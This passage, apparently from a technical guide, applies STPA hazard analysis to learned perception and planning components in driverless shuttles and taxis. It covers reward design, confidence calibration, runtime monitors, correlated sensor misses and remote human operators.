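| Sensor | Feedback flaw: the planner received a list without the person | The detector must list anyone near the path while the shuttle still has room to stop normally, in all the lighting conditions of the operating domain |
| Part that updates the process model | Process-model flaw: the image was correct, but the planner misread it | The planner must not treat a space as clear merely because it has recognised nothing there, and must check it against the distance sensor |
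| Control algorithm | Outside the learned part, as a feedback or process-model flaw: the algorithm chose a command to suit an empty road | The planner must pass parked vehicles slowly enough to stop if someone steps out, even when the list is empty |
| Whole controller | Only as the unsafe control action, with no internal list to explain it | The controller must not bring the moving shuttle within the minimum distance of a person, and a separate controller with its own sensor must stop the shuttle if it is about to |

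The detector would never be the control algorithm. In that row, the planner is the learned component, and the question is what it should do when its information is incomplete.

An engineer can calculate the detector's required range with the stopping-distance formula. If the planner responds within one second and brakes gently at 1.5 m/s², the shuttle covers up to 5.6 metres before the brakes take effect and another 10.3 metres while braking. The detector must therefore list the person while she is still at least 16 metres plus the minimum distance away.

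No learned detector will meet this requirement for every person, so the engineers also have to specify how often it may fail. A rate per image can mislead them. Suppose the detector processes ten images a second and misses a visible person in one out of ten. If the misses were independent, it would miss the same person in five consecutive images only once in 100,000 times. But the coat is just as dark in the fifth image as in the first, so misses tend to occur in consecutive images. A better requirement limits how long a visible person may stay off the list. The shuttle travels 2.8 metres in the half second it takes to process five images. Shahbeigi Roudposhti, Hawkins and Burton (2025), in *A Case Study on defining traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements*, regard systematically specifying traceable requirements for learned components as one of the most significant challenges in assuring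 their safety.

The requirements in the table are compatible, and the shuttle should meet as many of them as its design allows. An analyst who draws the detector as a sensor will most readily think of a better detector, although driving more slowly past parked vans might prevent more collisions. It therefore helps to choose one placement for the drawing and then ask the questions that the other placements raise. In every case, the emergency-braking supervisor may still save the pedestrian if its own distance sensor detects her.

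### When a wrong arrow changes the results

Leveson and Thomas claim that mistaking a command for feedback seldom matters, and this holds for the shuttle's detector. If an analyst wrongly draws the object list as a command to the planner, they consider in the third step what happens when the detector provides a list without the pedestrian. An analyst who draws the list as feedback finds the same miss in the fourth step, when asking why the planner kept the shuttle moving.

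This works only if the structure includes the planner's trajectory command and the analyst asks whether the information sent could be wrong. Leveson and Thomas illustrate their claim with missing or delayed information, but a learned detector can send a false list that is complete, on time and well formatted. Their full set of prompts for the fourth step includes incorrect feedback, so an analyst who uses all the prompts should find the detector's miss.

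The claim is weaker when a learned component's output combines information with a recommendation. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives an example. The company's driverless taxis use a vision-language model, a network that interprets images using broad knowledge learned largely from text. If a vehicle is on fire ahead but the lanes are clear, the model can send a signal that prompts the driving system to take another route or turn around.

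An analyst could draw that signal as feedback about the fire or as a command to turn around. If it is feedback, the analyst would naturally ask in the fourth step why the taxi drove towards the fire. But the taxi could also turn around on a fast road because the model mistook a sunset reflection for flames, and the analyst will find this danger only by considering unsafe turns among the contexts for the "trajectory" command. If the signal is a command, the analyst asks directly in the third step when it would be unsafe to give it and what happens if it comes too late. Lateness is a practical concern because Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes such models as too slow for real-time control. It is safest to examine a signal like this both ways.

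Joint training makes the distinction even less clear. By Leveson and Thomas's criteria, a source of feedback can work without information about the controller's goal. But if engineers train a detector together with a planner and reward only good driving, training shapes the detector's output to serve that goal. The detector could become worse at listing people far from the path without lowering the driving score. A remote operator or a monitor that relied on the same list would then have poorer information. Engineers can guard against this by continuing to train and test the detector for the accuracy of its list.

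The claim does not cover a monolithic controller, because it concerns an arrow that points the wrong way, and here the arrow is missing. The fourth step can find a mislabelled object list because it examines the information that reaches each controller. If the list is not in the diagram, the analyst traces the unsafe trajectory back to the camera image, which was correct. "The network did not respond to the person" is then a true loss scenario, but it adds little to the unsafe control action.

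### Hybrid designs and checking layers

Some developers keep explicit interfaces inside a system that they train end to end, or add a separate controller to check it, and Waymo does both. According to its 2025 account, the parts of its model exchange *embeddings*, which are learned lists of numbers that a person can't interpret by reading them, and training signals pass through the whole model. The model also produces explicit representations of objects, their attributes and the road layout, so the system can check its results while the taxi is driving.

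Waymo also uses a separate AI-based validation layer that checks every proposed trajectory against physical constraints and traffic laws. It calls this layer "non-negotiable" for taxis with no human driver. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, warns that competitors' growing reliance on single end-to-end systems is risky because even the best models "still hallucinate". Waymo competes with the companies it criticises, but an analyst can assess Waymo's design without relying on its claims about their systems.

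Unlike the shuttle's supervisor, the validation layer can reject a trajectory before the taxi follows it, so it belongs above the component that proposes trajectories. If the layer is drawn as a controller, the third step also covers its mistakes, such as accepting a dangerous trajectory, rejecting a safe one, or deciding too late. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025), which applies STPA to systems that use machine learning, likewise treats safeguards as controllers, and one of its examples of an unsafe control action is an output check suppressing correct answers. If the layer rejects a trajectory when the taxi is halfway across a tram line, the taxi needs a safe one to follow instead.

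The analyst must then find out where the validation layer gets its information. According to Waymo, the same decoder that generates trajectories also generates signals for validating them. If the layer had no other source of information about people on the road, it would miss the same pedestrians as the model, and checks against physics and traffic law would not reveal them. Waymo calls the layer independent but does not say in either of its accounts whether the layer has its own perception.

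Checking the explicit objects has a similar limit. The model can also use information from the embeddings that never appears among the objects, so the check covers only part of what led to the trajectory.

NVIDIA pairs an end-to-end driving system with a safety-certified classical stack that has its own perception and planning. In the Mercedes-Benz CLA, the end-to-end system does the core driving, and the classical stack runs in parallel as a guardrail. NVIDIA describes this as redundancy across sensing, planning and execution. In a control structure, these are two controllers of the same vehicle, each with its own feedback path. The classical stack's model of the road may still include a pedestrian whom the end-to-end system misses, unless both depend on a camera that does not capture her. The analyst needs to know which has priority when their commands conflict.

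Kou and colleagues propose monitors at several points instead. One assesses the vehicle's motion, another the quality of perception, and a third whether the trajectory is reasonable. Depending on the risk, the system prompts the driver to take over, reduces its performance, escalates to another function or shuts itself down. The perception monitor needs a perception module whose output it can examine, which a monolithic network does not provide. A trajectory monitor can still work with such a network, but it needs its own sensor and detector to catch the missed pedestrian. If that detector is also learned, the analyst must also decide where to place it in the control structure.

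## What a learned controller believes, commands and is told

After placing a learned component in the control structure, an analyst has to describe its responsibilities, process model, control actions and feedback, as with any controller. For a rule-based controller such as the shuttle's emergency-braking supervisor, the analyst can take most of this description from the specification and check it against the code. For a trained network, the analyst has to derive the description from the hazards and then test whether the network satisfies it.

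### Explicit and implicit process models

In the shuttle's original design, the planner has an *explicit* process model. The object list might contain the entry "pedestrian, 14 metres ahead, 2 metres to the right, walking left at 1.2 metres a second", and an engineer can compare each field with the street to find any errors. If a single network replaces the detector and the planner, the process model becomes *implicit*. Whatever the network represents about the pedestrian is spread over its *activations*, the intermediate numbers it computes between the camera image and the trajectory. The shuttle may still give way to the pedestrian every time, but an engineer can no longer look up the pedestrian's distance in a field.

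Much simpler controllers also have implicit beliefs. Leveson and Thomas mention the PID controller, a standard industrial regulator that calculates its command from the current error, the accumulated past error and the error's rate of change. They treat these three terms as beliefs about how the controlled process responds, and wrong beliefs can make the process unstable. An engineer who knows the process can work out what the controller's three settings assume about it, but nobody can do this for the millions of settings a driving network may have.

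### Listing distinctions instead of beliefs

An analyst can judge a learned controller by what it does, as a driving examiner judges a learner at a junction, because its internal model cannot be read directly. A responsibility requires the controller to act differently in different situations, so the analyst can list the situations it must distinguish. For each distinction, the analyst then asks what feedback the controller needs to make it and what test would show that it does.

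John Thomas's *context tables*, a tool used in STPA, can help with the list. *A Systematic and Semi-Automatic Safety-Based Test Case Generation Approach* (2016) describes how they combine the values of a controller's *process model variables*, which affect whether a command is safe, so that the analyst can judge the command in each combination. In conventional software, these variables are part of the program. For a network, the analyst can write the same table and use it as a list of differences that must show up in the network's behaviour.

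For the shuttle's planner, part of the list could look like this:

| The planner must distinguish | Feedback that makes this possible | Test |
|---|---|---|
| A person near the path from a clear path | Camera, distance sensor | Replay one street with and without a person, in varied clothing and light. The trajectory must slow whenever she is there |
| A space that is clear from a space it cannot see into | Camera, distance sensor | Replay an empty street with and without parked vans. The shuttle must go more slowly beside the vans |
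| A person who is waiting from one who is stepping out | Several images in sequence | Show clips that are identical until the person moves, and measure how soon the trajectory changes |
| A dry road from a slippery one | None yet | No test is worth running until a sensor or a weather report supplies the information |

The last row repeats a gap already found in the supervisor's feedback. This gap affects any planner, however well trained, because a network cannot respond to information it never receives.

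Each test changes one thing and holds the rest of the scene constant. If the trajectory stays the same, the controller does not make the distinction, even if its activations encode it. A changed trajectory is weaker evidence, because the network may have responded to something that usually accompanies the person. If everyone in the test scenes stands at a zebra crossing, the network could pass the test by slowing for the stripes. The engineers also need scenes with people and no crossing, and with a crossing and no people.

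Combinations quickly become too numerous to test in full. Four two-way distinctions give 16 contexts, and ten give 1,024. The analyst has to choose, probably starting with combinations that shorten the time to react or lengthen the stopping distance, such as a person who steps out from behind a van on a wet road. The list is also a minimum, since it contains only the distinctions that somebody thought of. A network may learn other useful distinctions, but engineers cannot rely on them without testing them too.

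### Why a reward is not a responsibility

During training, a *reward function* scores a learned planner's behaviour and a *loss function* scores its errors. Training adjusts the network to raise the reward or lower the loss. These functions resemble a statement of the planner's task, but neither is suitable as the responsibility in the planner's box, because good results in some cases can offset bad results in others and a responsibility has to apply to every case.

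Suppose the shuttle's developers give the planner one point for each second it saves and subtract 1,000 points each time the moving shuttle comes within the minimum distance of a person. The shuttle passes a 30-metre row of parked vans in about five seconds at 20 km/h and about eleven seconds at 10 km/h, so the faster speed earns roughly five more points. If a person steps out too close to a fast shuttle once in 1,000 passes, and slowing down would always prevent the violation, the expected penalty for the faster speed is only one point per pass, so training will favour it.

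Raising the penalty to 10,000 points increases the expected penalty on this street to ten points, which is enough to make slowing down the better choice. On a quieter street, where someone steps out once in 10,000 passes, the expected penalty is one point again, and driving fast still earns a higher reward. Any finite penalty leaves some probability below which the reward favours taking the risk. An extremely large penalty could make the shuttle stay in the depot, where it never incurs the penalty. The responsibility, by contrast, is to pass parked vehicles slowly enough to stop if someone steps out, however quiet the street.

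A detector's loss function can also fail to match the detector's responsibility. If the function counts every labelled object equally, it penalises a missed bird as heavily as a missed child. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, a study of detectors that overlook people, note that small birds and distant vehicles matter less for immediate safety than pedestrians do. Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, cite measures that account for this using an object's distance and the time left before a collision. Such measures suit the shuttle better, but they still average over many objects.

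The planner also receives no reward while it drives, unless it continues to learn in service, so the reward is not feedback to the operating controller. The people who train the planner choose the reward, and an analyst can record it as their choice. In the fourth step of STPA, the analyst can compare the reward with the planner's responsibility and look for situations, such as the row of vans, in which a high score coincides with a violated constraint.

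### Naming a command that changes ten times a second

Suppose the planner issues a new trajectory ten times a second, each covering the next five seconds and replacing the one before. That is 36,000 commands an hour, too many for anyone to examine individually, and the label "trajectory" alone doesn't show what could be wrong with one.

Leveson and Thomas address a similar problem in their airliner brake example. They show that an analyst can treat braking as one continuous command with a duration, or as separate start and stop commands, and find the same dangers either way. For the shuttle, the analyst can conveniently treat the whole stream of messages as one continuous control action, "follow trajectory", with path and speed as parameters. The context then describes the street and the shuttle's position, so the analyst does not need to refer to individual messages.

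| Type | "Follow trajectory" |
|---|---|
| The planner does not give the command | The planner sends nothing new while the shuttle is moving, and the last trajectory runs out |
| The planner gives the command | The path passes within the minimum distance of a person, or the speed beside parked vans is too high to stop |
| The command comes too early, too late or out of order | The trajectory begins to slow only when the person is closer than the stopping distance, or an older trajectory arrives after a newer one and replaces it |
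| The command stops too soon or lasts too long | The slow trajectory ends before the shuttle has passed the last van, or the shuttle keeps following a trajectory after a person has walked into its path |

Some analysts may prefer to name manoeuvres, such as "proceed", "slow down" and "stop". This makes the first type of unsafe control action easier to apply, because a planner that always sends some trajectory may still fail to send a stop. However, an end-to-end network outputs only a series of positions and speeds, so "stop" is the analyst's classification. The analyst has to define it in the notes in measurable terms, for example as a trajectory whose speed reaches zero before the shuttle enters the minimum distance.

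A stream of commands can also go wrong in a way that few people would notice from a single command. For example, each trajectory might hold the current speed for one second and then brake gently at 1.5 m/s². If the shuttle is travelling at 20 km/h and a person is standing 20 metres ahead, the first trajectory would stop the shuttle in 15.8 metres, about four metres short of the person. But a tenth of a second later, a new trajectory replaces it and again begins with one second at the current speed. After ten replacements, the shuttle has travelled 5.6 metres without braking, even though every trajectory included braking. The person is now 14.4 metres away, and the shuttle still needs 15.8 metres to stop under the latest trajectory.

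Baumgart and Punnekkat would see this as a weakness of the method. In *Identifying hazardous system behaviour*, they applied STPA to driverless haulers in a quarry and objected that it examines one control action at a time, which they say makes it impossible to find dangers that arise from a combination of actions. That is too strong, because Leveson and Thomas allow the context of an unsafe control action to mention previous actions. But the four types of unsafe control action don't prompt the analyst to look for postponed braking. When a controller keeps replacing a command, it helps to ask what happens if the shuttle carries out only the first tenth of a second of each version. The unsafe control action should then describe the shuttle's actual braking, which has to begin while enough distance remains to stop.

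### Confidence scores as feedback

Most of the planner's feedback, such as camera images, distances and wheel speed, describes the street or the shuttle. A learned component can also supply feedback about how far to trust its output, such as a confidence score. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) applies the four types of unsafe control action to feedback as well as to commands. This helps the analyst examine what happens if a confidence score is missing, misleading, late or out of date.

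A confidence score is informative only if it matches how often the detector is right. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of detectors used outside the conditions they were trained for, calls a detector *calibrated* when its scores match the actual probability of being correct, so that about 80% of detections with a score of 0.8 are right. Detectors often become miscalibrated outside their training conditions. Their scores may be too high or too low, and the error can vary by object type and by part of the image.

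Engineers usually measure this with the *expected calibration error*. They group detections by score, find the gap between the average score and the share of correct detections in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. If a detector gives 100 objects a score of 0.8 and 60 of them are real, the gap for that group is 0.2. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) compared several detectors in different weather conditions. For Faster R-CNN, a widely used older design, the error was 0.20 in clear weather and 0.28 in rain. Detectors of the YOLO family, which find and classify objects in a single pass, had consistently low errors in every condition. Swapping one detector for another may therefore change what the score means, even if the arrow in the control structure is still labelled "confidence". The team then has to reset any threshold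 that another controller applies to the score.

Engineers can correct the scores after training, but most corrections rely on a sample from the same conditions as the training data. *Query2Uncertainty* (2026) found that two methods that calibrate scores during training did little for 3D object detectors. Better scores do not guarantee better detection. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) discusses an earlier experiment on foggy street scenes in which recalibration improved the scores, but fog still made the detector worse at locating objects. In another experiment it discusses, a detector's errors on unfamiliar data were mostly missed objects. Both experiments set their thresholds once, on familiar data, so neither could guarantee a miss rate in the new conditions.

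The main limitation of confidence as a safety signal is that only detected objects receive a score, so a pedestrian whom the detector misses has none. In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) tested how well confidence reveals misses by a detector that uses lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. When a random frame with a missed object is compared with a random frame without one, the frame with the miss has the lower confidence only 44% of the time, which is worse than chance. They suggest that crowded frames explain this result, because they contain more objects to miss but also more objects that the detector recognises with high confidence.

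A low score on a detection is a good reason for the shuttle's planner to slow down, but neither a high score nor an empty list of detected objects is a reason to speed up.

### Detectors of unfamiliar input

Developers can add a separate monitor that flags input unlike the training data. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) applies such monitors to vision-based aircraft landing because networks tend to do well on data like those they were trained on and worse on other data. The paper distinguishes *semantic* shifts, such as a new class of object or a strange interaction between objects, from *covariate* shifts, in which familiar content looks different, as a street does in fog.

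But a detector can work on unfamiliar input and fail on familiar input. The shuttle may pass a house in an unusual colour and still detect every pedestrian, or miss a pedestrian in a dark coat on a familiar street. Zimmermann and colleagues tested this with a YOLO detector, which found 64.3% of the people in a large collection of everyday photographs. They then used several monitors to reject suspicious images and measured the detection rate on the rest. With three standard novelty monitors, the rate rose only to about 65%.

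Zimmermann and colleagues trained their own monitor on images in which the detector had missed someone. It compares the detector's activations with those of a general-purpose vision network and rejects the image if the two disagree. Among the accepted images, the detector found 84.5% of the people. On unfamiliar types of image, such as cartoons, sketches and scenes in bad weather, the detector found an average of 34.2% of people in the images their monitor accepted, against 32.8% with the best standard novelty monitor, which did better on sketches and handmade objects. These results do not support their claim of large margins over other monitors on such images. The monitor's benefit is large only when images resemble the training data, although a safety engineer might want it most for unfamiliar ones.

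Yatbaz and colleagues built a monitor to detect when a car's lidar detector misses road users in a corridor 50 metres long and 11 metres wide ahead of the car. The monitor uses simple statistics of the detector's activations over several frames. The detector missed at least one object in 918 of 6,019 test frames, or about 15%. The table shows the trade-offs in catching these frames. The last column is calculated from their results.

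| Frames with a miss that the monitor catches | False alarms among good frames | Share of all alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 24% | 27% |
| 80% | 50% | 22% |
| 95% | 76% | 18% |

The activations therefore carry some trace of the detector's misses, which is slight evidence about what an implicit process model contains. As feedback, the signal is weak. At the highest setting, the chance of a miss when the alarm sounds is 18%, up from 15%, and a shuttle that slowed for every alarm would be slow most of the time. The monitor also doesn't indicate where the missed object is, so the planner could slow down but not steer away from it. Yatbaz and colleagues present the monitor as a lightweight supporting signal, not a standalone safety mechanism.

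### Leaving the operating domain

The operating domain that engineers define may not match the training data. Suppose the developers trained the detector on snowy streets, but the fleet operator has approved the shuttle only for dry roads. Snow is then outside the domain, but a novelty monitor would raise no alarm because the training data included it. The monitor also could not detect many of the domain's boundaries, because they do not appear in an image.

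Yang and colleagues describe the domain with six elements from the US road-safety agency NHTSA: physical infrastructure, operational constraints such as speed limits, objects, connectivity, environmental conditions, and zones. A camera does not show the shuttle's radio link, which falls under connectivity, or the edge of the approved town centre, which falls under zones. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) therefore recommends monitoring the context and the flow of data as well as the sensor readings, the model and its output.

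Each boundary needs its own row in the analysis, with a source of information and a controller that can act on it. Fog is one example. To stop gently from 20 km/h, the planner needs about 16 metres plus the minimum distance, so the domain should exclude any visibility shorter than that. The fleet operator checks the weather in the morning, but fog may form beside the river an hour later. The shuttle therefore has to measure visibility itself and send the result to the planner, which can slow it down, and to the fleet operator, which can withdraw the other shuttles. If the signal went only to the remote operator's screen, the shuttle would continue at full speed until that person reacted.

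How much warning the shuttle gets before leaving its domain depends on the boundary. The planner can use a map to locate the edge of a zone 200 metres ahead and stop the shuttle before it crosses. Fog or a lost radio link may put the shuttle outside its domain without warning, and it must then stop safely in conditions it is not approved to drive in. Kou and colleagues treat operation outside the domain as a hazard in its own right, so the analyst must look for every command that could take the vehicle out of the domain or keep it outside.

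### Unsafe behaviour without a fault

When the shuttle's detector misses the woman in the dark coat, no part has broken and the program runs as its developers built it. Safety engineers call the weakness behind this miss a *functional insufficiency*, meaning that the specification is incomplete or the system does not perform well enough in some situation. The situation that exposes the weakness is a *triggering condition*, here a dark coat at dusk between two vans. ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles, covers dangers of this kind and foreseeable misuse, under the name *safety of the intended functionality*, or SOTIF. A companion standard, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions.

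The standard sorts driving scenarios into four areas, according to whether the developers know about them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour. Yang and colleagues explain the scheme from a draft:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| Unknown | Area 4 | Area 3 |

The dark-coat scenario starts in area 3. It moves to area 2 once a test or an analyst reveals it. If the developers then make the shuttle slow down beside parked vans, it can move to area 1. The developers have to show that the risk remaining in areas 2 and 3 is acceptably low.

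STPA suits this task because it can identify hazards even when no component has failed. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025) includes a study that used STPA on a lane-keeping system to find hazardous commands and examine functional insufficiencies under various triggering conditions. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* goes further and treats any learned model as an inherently "unreliable" module, so the surrounding controllers must prevent harm.

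Yang and colleagues try to find triggering conditions by adding a *driving-environment model* to the control structure of their motorway car. Their tactical controller, which decides on manoeuvres, has four parts: feedback and other inputs, models, decision making, and the execution of its decisions. The driving-environment model is one of the models and draws only on the elements of the operating domain that matter on a motorway. Analysts can then derive scenarios from the interaction between the controllers and the environment instead of starting from a huge catalogue. In their view, this makes it theoretically possible to leave nothing out.

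This is a sensible way to make an implicit process model partly explicit. The environment model specifies what the controller should take into account, much as the list of distinctions does, even if a network does the driving. The claim about completeness is harder to accept, because analysts can work through every combination of elements in a model and still miss something on a motorway that the model lacks, which is the kind of case area 3 is for.

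The published results also don't show what the environment model contributes. Yang and colleagues leave its details to a later paper. They report 13 hazards and 24 control flows, but the 24 cover only the strategic and operational controllers, not the tactical controller, which they consider the most critical. In their sample of ten unsafe control actions, the controller is the whole driving system, and the contexts are phrases such as "unplanned situations while driving". None includes weather, the road surface or a particular kind of road user. An environment model should make such contexts more specific, so that analysts consider, for example, braking for a stopped vehicle just beyond the crest of a hill in heavy rain.

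### Shared blind spots

A common remedy for functional insufficiency is a second component that checks the first. How much it helps depends on whether the two miss the same things. Suppose the shuttle's detector misses 1% of people near the path, and a monitor with its own sensor misses 5%. If the misses are independent, both components miss

0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005, or 0.05% of people.

But if the monitor misses half of the people whom the detector misses, the result is

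0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, or 0.5% of people.

The second figure is ten times the first, but tests of the monitor alone would not reveal the difference, because the monitor misses 500 out of 10,000 people in both cases. The detector misses 100 of the 10,000, and the monitor also misses five of those 100 in the independent case and 50 in the other.

Dependence can arise even when neither component influences the other. For example, two detectors might each miss 1% of people in daylight and 40% after dark, with one person in ten appearing after dark. Within each lighting condition, their misses are independent. Over the whole day, each detector misses 4.9% of people, and multiplying the two rates suggests that both miss the same person 0.24% of the time. The true figure is 1.6%, nearly all of it after dark, because darkness makes the same people hard for both to detect.

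Engineers met this problem long before neural networks. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who later developed STAMP, tested the hope that teams writing the same program separately would make different mistakes, so that a majority vote would be right. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) recounts that the programs failed together significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated* (2021) reached a similar preliminary conclusion about neural networks for perception, but its findings did not directly cover combinations of different sensors, such as camera and lidar.

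Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) provide figures for that combination in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*. They ran a camera-only detector and a lidar-only detector on the same recorded drives and noted which detectors found each of 187,544 objects. The sensor miss rates and independence figures below are calculated from their results.

| Objects | Camera misses | Lidar misses | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, measured |
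|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within 10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 2.9% | 5.2% |
| 10 to 30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 13.2% | 19.7% |
| Pedestrians at all distances | 57.9% | 50.8% | 29.4% | 37.1% |

Within 10 metres, both detectors missed the same object almost twice as often as they would if their misses were independent. The lidar detector missed 28% of the objects that the camera detector missed and 13% of those that the camera detector found.

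The absolute miss rates should not alarm passengers, because Cao and colleagues tested research detectors frame by frame, counted an object as detected only if its position was fairly accurate, and included many objects that were far away or partly hidden. The factor of almost two does not apply to the shuttle either. These detectors each miss so many objects that their shared misses cannot be ten times the number expected under independence, as they are in the 1% and 5% example. With better detectors, the few remaining misses may be the cases that are hard for every sensor. Cao and colleagues also did not include weather or lighting among the attributes they used to explain the misses, so the data do not show how much of the overlap comes from darkness or rain.

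Other causes of shared misses lie outside the detectors. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) points out that software that combines sensor readings often assumes the sensors degrade independently. A frozen or delayed image can corrupt the data before the readings are combined. The analyst should therefore look for anything the detector and the monitor share, such as a clock, a power supply or a dirty windscreen.

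Monitors that raise an alarm when two components disagree cannot detect a mistake that both make. *Harnessing Disagreement* (2026) measured such shared mistakes outside driving, in two AI agents that triage cases. Each agent was wrong in just under 20% of cases, and both were wrong in 13.4%. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong in 3.8%. More than half of the combined system's errors occurred when the agents agreed.

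Nagao and Machida propose a way to measure the overlap for object detectors. They count how many objects at least one detector gets right and how many all of them get right. In their example, two detectors examine a picture of a person, a bicycle and a dog. Both find the person, one finds the bicycle and neither finds the dog. The best possible result from combining them is two out of three, because no voting rule can recover an object that both missed, and the worst is one out of three.

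The shuttle's monitor should be required to detect 95% of the people whom the detector misses. This allows only the better of the two results in the sum, whereas a requirement to detect 95% of all people would allow either. It is also easier to test than it looks. The engineers can collect 100 of the detector's misses and run the monitor on those alone, and a monitor that misses about five will be easy to tell from one that misses about 50.

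Even the worse monitor halves the number of people the shuttle misses, so it is worth having. To protect the people both components miss, the shuttle needs a safeguard that does not depend on detecting them, such as driving slowly past parked vans even when the street looks empty.

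## Human supervisors, remote operators and functions taken over from a crew

A remote operator watching the shuttle's video may notice a pedestrian whom both the detector and its monitor miss, but the operator's three-second delay rules out emergency braking. Analysts draw the operator as a controller like any other. People work differently from software internally, however, and Leveson and Thomas provide a separate model for human controllers in an appendix to their handbook.

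### Four mental models

In this model, a human controller chooses control actions and keeps four mental models up to date. They cover the controlled process, the automation, the environment and other controllers. For the shuttle's remote operator, they might go wrong like this:

| Mental model of | What the remote operator believes | What is true |
|---|---|---|
| The controlled process | The shuttle is standing still behind a parked van | The video froze ten seconds ago and the shuttle has moved |
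| The automation | "Go on past obstacle" covers this van only | The planner also applies it to the next van |
| The environment | The oncoming lane is clear | A cyclist is approaching outside the camera's view |
| Other controllers | The fleet operator still allows shuttles on this street | The fleet operator closed the street a minute ago |

An analyst who gives the operator a single process model can easily overlook the second row. The operator may know exactly where the shuttle is and still be wrong about what the planner will do next.

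People update these models using displays, information from other controllers, their own senses and the controls themselves. For example, a driver who feels the steering wheel move may conclude that the automation has commanded a turn. A remote operator can't feel the wheel move or smell hot brakes. Nobody designed these sensations as feedback, so an analyst who lists only the vehicle's sensors won't notice that they are lost when the driver moves to a control room.

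People also tend to assume that a command they have given has taken effect, although the automation may have blocked it. Leveson and Thomas describe a maintenance worker on a military aircraft who set a mechanical interlock to keep the bomb bay door from closing on him. While the interlock was set, people in the cockpit commanded the door to close. The command stayed pending for several hours, and when the worker released the interlock, the door closed and killed him. Similarly, if the shuttle's planner rejects "go on past obstacle" because a child is in front, the command must expire. Otherwise, the shuttle might set off as soon as the child steps aside, when the operator has stopped watching.

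Harrington's 2025 thesis, *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of Sociotechnical Systems*, supervised by Leveson, adapts a newer controller model for people. The main change is to replace the controller's current state with its current goal. A vending machine's response to a button depends on its state, such as whether payment has been made, while a person's response depends on what they are trying to achieve. For example, a remote operator with six shuttles waiting may approve a manoeuvre that they would question at a quieter time.

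Harrington also gives analysts prompts for problems with authority. A controller may have correct feedback and know the right action but lack the power to take it. For example, a remote operator may suspect that a shuttle's brakes are weak when only the fleet operator can withdraw it. A controller may also skip a required check of information because the information has almost never been wrong. Harrington's prompts are meant for engineers without training in human factors, while Leveson and Thomas recommend bringing in a specialist. Some causes lie outside the person and the display. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) lists errors and omissions in procedures, documentation and spoken instructions among the causes that analysts commonly consider.

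### Modes, and who is in command

A *mode* is a setting or phase that changes how a system behaves. Leveson and Thomas distinguish four kinds:

- the mode of the controlled process, such as takeoff or cruise
- the mode of the automation, such as normal operation or fault handling
- the *supervisory mode*, which identifies who or what is commanding the automation at the moment
- the display mode, which determines what information the person sees

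*Mode confusion* arises when a controller believes the system is in one mode when it is actually in another. On Air France flight 447, which crashed, the autopilot disconnected after a speed probe iced over. The fly-by-wire system, which turns the pilots' inputs into movements of the control surfaces, kept working but changed to a mode without stall protection. A crew in this situation has to know about both changes, because the aircraft will no longer prevent a stall.

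The supervisory mode needs an entry in the process model of every controller involved. Suppose the shuttle has stopped at roadworks. The planner and the remote operator each hold a belief about who decides when it moves:

| | The planner's record: the operator decides | The planner's record: the planner decides |
|---|---|---|
| **The operator believes: I decide** | Consistent | The shuttle may drive off while the operator is still checking the street |
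| **The operator believes: the planner decides** | The shuttle waits for a command that nobody is going to give | Consistent |

A drawing with only a "go on" arrow doesn't reveal either mismatch. The analyst can add commands for taking and returning the decision, and feedback that shows the operator what the planner has recorded.

Learned controllers are harder to supervise because they can change their behaviour without changing mode. According to Leveson and Thomas, people are easily confused by automation that is nondeterministic, or that behaves one way most of the time and differently in a few special cases. A learned planner might pass nearly every parked van in the same way, then stop for one with an unusual reflection. No mode indicator could show this change, because the engineers never defined a mode for it. The remote operator has to learn from experience how the planner behaves,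 and has little experience of the rare exceptions.

### Authority in both directions

TCAS, an aircraft collision-avoidance system, warns pilots about nearby aircraft and can issue a *resolution advisory*, such as an instruction to climb. Pilots must follow this instruction, even though it is called an advisory. Leveson and Thomas therefore say that TCAS controls the pilots in some respects, but that the pilots also control how TCAS generates its advisories through the settings they enter.

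TCAS and the crew each issue commands to the other, so placing one above the other shows only one of the two relationships. The analyst can place them side by side and draw two commands, "resolution advisory" towards the crew and "settings" towards TCAS. If the analyst draws TCAS only as an instrument below the crew, the advisory becomes feedback, and the analyst will not examine in the third step of STPA when issuing one would be unsafe. Drawing TCAS only above the crew leaves out what the crew can do to it. For example, pilots can restart TCAS in flight, but it starts with values that assume the aircraft is on the ground.

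Organisations can create the same ambiguity. The US aviation regulator divides some decisions equally between pilots and the airline's operations centre, and Leveson and Thomas report that confusion over who was deciding has contributed to accidents.

A learned system that monitors its driver is a similar case. Some cars use sensors to judge whether the driver is drowsy, inattentive or drunk, and the automation adjusts its behaviour to match. The driver commands the automation, but the automation also has a model of the driver. If it can only light a warning lamp, the analyst can draw the warning as feedback. If it can slow the car or keep control of the steering when the driver tries to take it back, it has authority over the driver's control of the car, and the analyst should draw these actions as commands.

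An analyst who draws the driver monitor only as a sensor may never consider when refusing the driver control would be dangerous. A camera might classify an alert driver in sunglasses as asleep when she needs to steer around a lorry. It might also classify a driver as attentive when her eyes are on the road but her mind is elsewhere. The driver needs feedback too, and Leveson and Thomas include an optional arrow to represent information about whether the sensor is working and what it has detected.

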